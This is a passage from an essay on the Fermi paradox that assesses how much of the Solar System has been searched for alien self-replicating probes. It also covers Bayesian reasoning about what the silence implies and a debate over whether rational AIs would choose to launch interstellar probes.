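*There Is No Fermi Paradox* (Freitas, 1985) also attacks the argument's logic. The argument assumes that if aliens exist, they are probably here, and that if they are here, we have probably seen them. Even if both assumptions are true, aliens could exist without our having seen them. If each "probably" means 80%, there is a 36% chance of seeing nothing even if aliens exist. Freitas is right that the argument isn't a proof, but he goes too far in saying that probability theory can't rescue it because there are no statistics on aliens. Without statistics, we can't calculate how likely aliens are, but we can still work out how much a failed search should change an existing estimate.

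### How much of the Solar System anyone has searched

Freitas suggested looking for objects 1 to 10 metres across, large enough to hold an antenna and survive small impacts for millions of years. In 1985, he estimated that spacecraft had photographed about 1% of the Moon in enough detail to show such objects, and that at least 99.999% of the space around the Sun had not been searched for them. Spacecraft have since photographed much more of the Moon in that detail.

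| Place | Best coverage | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's surface | Photographs with a resolution of 0.5 metres | Buried or broken objects, and small ones that look like boulders |
| Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where gravity helps objects stay in place | Telescope searches around 1980, which found nothing | Small or dark objects |
| Vesta and Ceres, the largest bodies in the asteroid belt | Maps with pixels roughly 20 and 35 metres wide | Anything the size of a probe |
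| Nearly all the rest of the belt | Points of light in telescopes | Almost everything |

Ellery overstates the case in considering the lunar maps good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface, though not buried ones, because somebody also has to examine the pictures. At half-metre resolution, a one-metre probe covers only about four pixels. In one test, a neural network that had learned what ordinary lunar ground looks like picked out the Apollo 15 lander as unusual. Other programs have found a crashed Ranger probe and more Apollo hardware. These tests show that the method can work, but they covered places where researchers already knew there was something to find.

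The asteroid belt is the obvious place for a factory, but it has barely been searched. It contains roughly a million asteroids more than a kilometre across. A dark 10-metre probe among them would be hundreds of times too faint to appear in a single image from the Rubin Observatory, the new survey telescope in Chile. The James Webb Space Telescope has detected belt asteroids about that small, but only in tiny patches of sky, and we can't tell a rock from a machine when all we see is a point of light.

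### Traces of mining and reactors

Ellery also asks what a factory would leave behind. On an asteroid, it may leave very little. A good replicator would recycle its chemicals and old machines and use its purified metal in its products. The leftover clays would resemble the asteroid's own. Many asteroids are heaps of rubble, so even a mine could look natural. Porcelain insulators would be hard to mistake for anything natural, but a factory that recycled thoroughly would reuse those too.

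He thinks the Moon is a better place to look, because its gravity makes materials easier to handle and its crust contains thorium for nuclear fuel. A reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233 and split it, and the products include neodymium-144 and barium-137. An unusual ratio of thorium to either of these could reveal an ancient reactor. Scientists used a similar method to identify a natural reactor in Gabon that ran about 1.8 billion years ago, after finding that its uranium contained too little uranium-235.

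Ellery expects a widespread signature from 1.5 million lunar factories, which would burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. But a single factory using 2 megawatts would burn about 2.5 kg a year, or 1.3 tonnes over a 500-year build. Finding so little waste on the Moon would take extraordinary luck. Ellery also suggests, more speculatively, that visitors might have buried a gift there, perhaps a self-replicating machine, in exchange for the resources they took.

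### How far silence should lower confidence

The absence of known probes is evidence about several things at once: how many civilisations arose, how many of them launched probes, whether replication works, and whether we would have noticed. If replication doesn't work, we should expect to find no replicating probes. If it does work, the chance of finding none is roughly

chance of silence = e^(−n)

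where n is the number of civilisations with enough time to reach us × the share that launched probes × the chance that we would have noticed any one civilisation's probes. Bayes' rule then gives the new confidence that replication works:

new confidence = old confidence × e^(−n) ÷ (old confidence × e^(−n) + 1 − old confidence)

Suppose someone starts 50% confident in the idea and thinks one civilisation in ten would launch probes. The table compares a 10% chance of noticing the probes, which may be generous for today's searches, with the 90% chance a very thorough search might give.

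| Civilisations with time to reach us | Confidence after silence, 10% chance of noticing | Confidence after silence, 90% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (probably none) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 48% | 29% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | Practically 0 |

The absence of probes can therefore be almost no evidence against the idea or nearly rule it out, depending on how common civilisations are. Nobody knows that number, and using an average for it is misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 1,000 civilisations and a 90% chance of 0.01. The average is about 100, but with a 10% chance of noticing probes, confidence in the idea falls only to 47%, compared with 27% if there were certainly 100. A paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, discussed in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), similarly argues that an empty galaxy is no great surprise given how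 little anyone knows about the origin of life and intelligence.

In this example, silence also halves the chance that civilisations are common, from 10% to about 5%. It is evidence against civilisations being common and probes working, but it doesn't show which of the two is false. *The Great Filter*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, applies this reasoning to what might stop dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. It concludes that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news for us. Discovering many old civilisations but none of their probes would move the estimate towards the bottom row of the table.

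All this concerns probes that can spread across the whole galaxy. If copying errors stopped every expansion 225 light-years from home, as in Kowald's example, each would reach only about one star in a million. Even if 1,000 civilisations launched probes, the chance that any reached the Sun would be only about 0.1%. The absence of alien probes here is therefore very weak evidence that probes couldn't settle nearby stars.

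The astronomer David Kipping extends the argument to other galaxies. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), he calculates that if probes spread at 0.1c, one expansion for every 24 quadrillion stars would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. This has little bearing on slow probes, because at 0.01c they would need 250 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, with nowhere to stop for repairs.

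Kipping also considers why the absence of probes may be weaker evidence than it looks. If probes made every system they reached uninhabitable, observers like us could exist only in systems they had not reached, however common probes were elsewhere. How much to allow for this effect is unsettled in the theory of observer selection. The effect matters much less for probes that mine a few asteroids and leave the planets alone.

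### Would a rational AI send probes?

In a 2026 dispute over what share of civilisations would launch self-replicating probes, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued that as civilisations grow too complex for their members to manage, they will hand more of their big decisions to AI. Tomaswick (2026) explains in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that, in Popov's view, a rational AI would reject romance, conquest and prestige as reasons for space travel. If there are no better reasons to expand, advanced civilisations would stay at home. The absence of alien probes would then be little evidence that such probes can't work, but our own AI might also advise us not to build them.

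Sergey Ivliev replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that AI would remove the bad reasons for expanding and leave good ones, such as keeping a backup of life and knowledge. "Autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" is his name for a threshold that a civilisation passes when it has:

- AI that can manage long operations away from the home planet without constant supervision;
- robots that can build, maintain and partly repair things;
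- the ability to turn local ice, metals and soil into supplies;
- factories away from home that make at least some critical parts;
- computers and archives that can run for centuries on local energy;
- probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars.

He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold. It doesn't require complete self-replication, so a civilisation could pass it while still importing some parts.

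Ivliev's main estimates are for a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light, which has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe produced two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

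Ten kilograms is far too little for any factory that engineers have designed. Even Borgue and Hein's 70 kg probe needs a third of its mass from Earth. But the conclusion that probes take few resources to launch still holds for a much larger payload. Launching a 100-tonne factory at 0.01c every year would take an average of 14 gigawatts, not counting engine losses and braking. A civilisation with industry across its own planetary system could supply that much power.

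Ivliev gets from "cheap" to "would be done" with a simple test. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that destroys a civilisation confined to one place, V the value it puts on its survival and heritage, and c the cost of the programme. Sending backups is rational if

p × V > c

Since c is tiny, he argues, even a small risk is enough.

This leaves out two things. The backup may fail, and self-replicating probes may themselves cause a disaster. If q is the chance that the backup works when needed, and r is the added chance that the programme destroys its makers, the test becomes

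p × q × V > c + r × V

When probes cost almost nothing, this is nearly the same as p × q > r. Making probes cheaper or valuing survival more then makes almost no difference. If p is 1% and q is one in 1,000, the programme is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of destroying the civilisation by less than one in 100,000. Ivliev expects AI to keep that risk low by limiting replication, but nobody knows whether such limits would last.

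The test also compares interstellar backups only with doing nothing. An archive in the outer Solar System would survive most disasters on Earth, cost less and be ready within decades. Interstellar backups add protection only against something that destroys or takes over the whole system, such as a hostile AI or the death of the star.

Ivliev's other argument, which is close to Hart's, is that it would be strange if every civilisation refused to launch probes. If each has a 1% chance of launching them, the chance that none of 1,000 does so is about one in 23,000. With only three civilisations, the chance is 97%. The calculation also assumes that civilisations decide independently. If advanced AIs all reach the same decision by reasoning, as Popov's explanation requires, a thousand civilisations may be no more likely to launch probes than one. Ivliev thinks their values would still differ.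 Nobody has evidence about how alien AIs decide, so argument can't settle this part of the dispute.

Ivliev concludes from the lack of clear evidence of probes that old, stable civilisations beyond his threshold probably never arose in the part of the galaxy from which probes could have reached us. He considers this simpler than supposing that such civilisations spread very thinly, remain hidden or all refuse to launch probes. If he is right, humanity is early and slow settlement might still work, though he warns that the threshold may be hard to reach safely.

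The same paper predicts that successful probes would be small, mostly dormant and hard to detect, which makes their apparent absence much weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 civilisations had time to reach us, one in ten launched probes, and we had a 0.1% chance of noticing any one civilisation's probes. We would still have a 90% chance of having seen nothing. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and other stable orbits for small artefacts, and looking for brief, low-power signals. Until we have searched much more, the Solar System's apparent emptiness is better evidence against conspicuous alien industry than against the hard-to-detect probes he describes.
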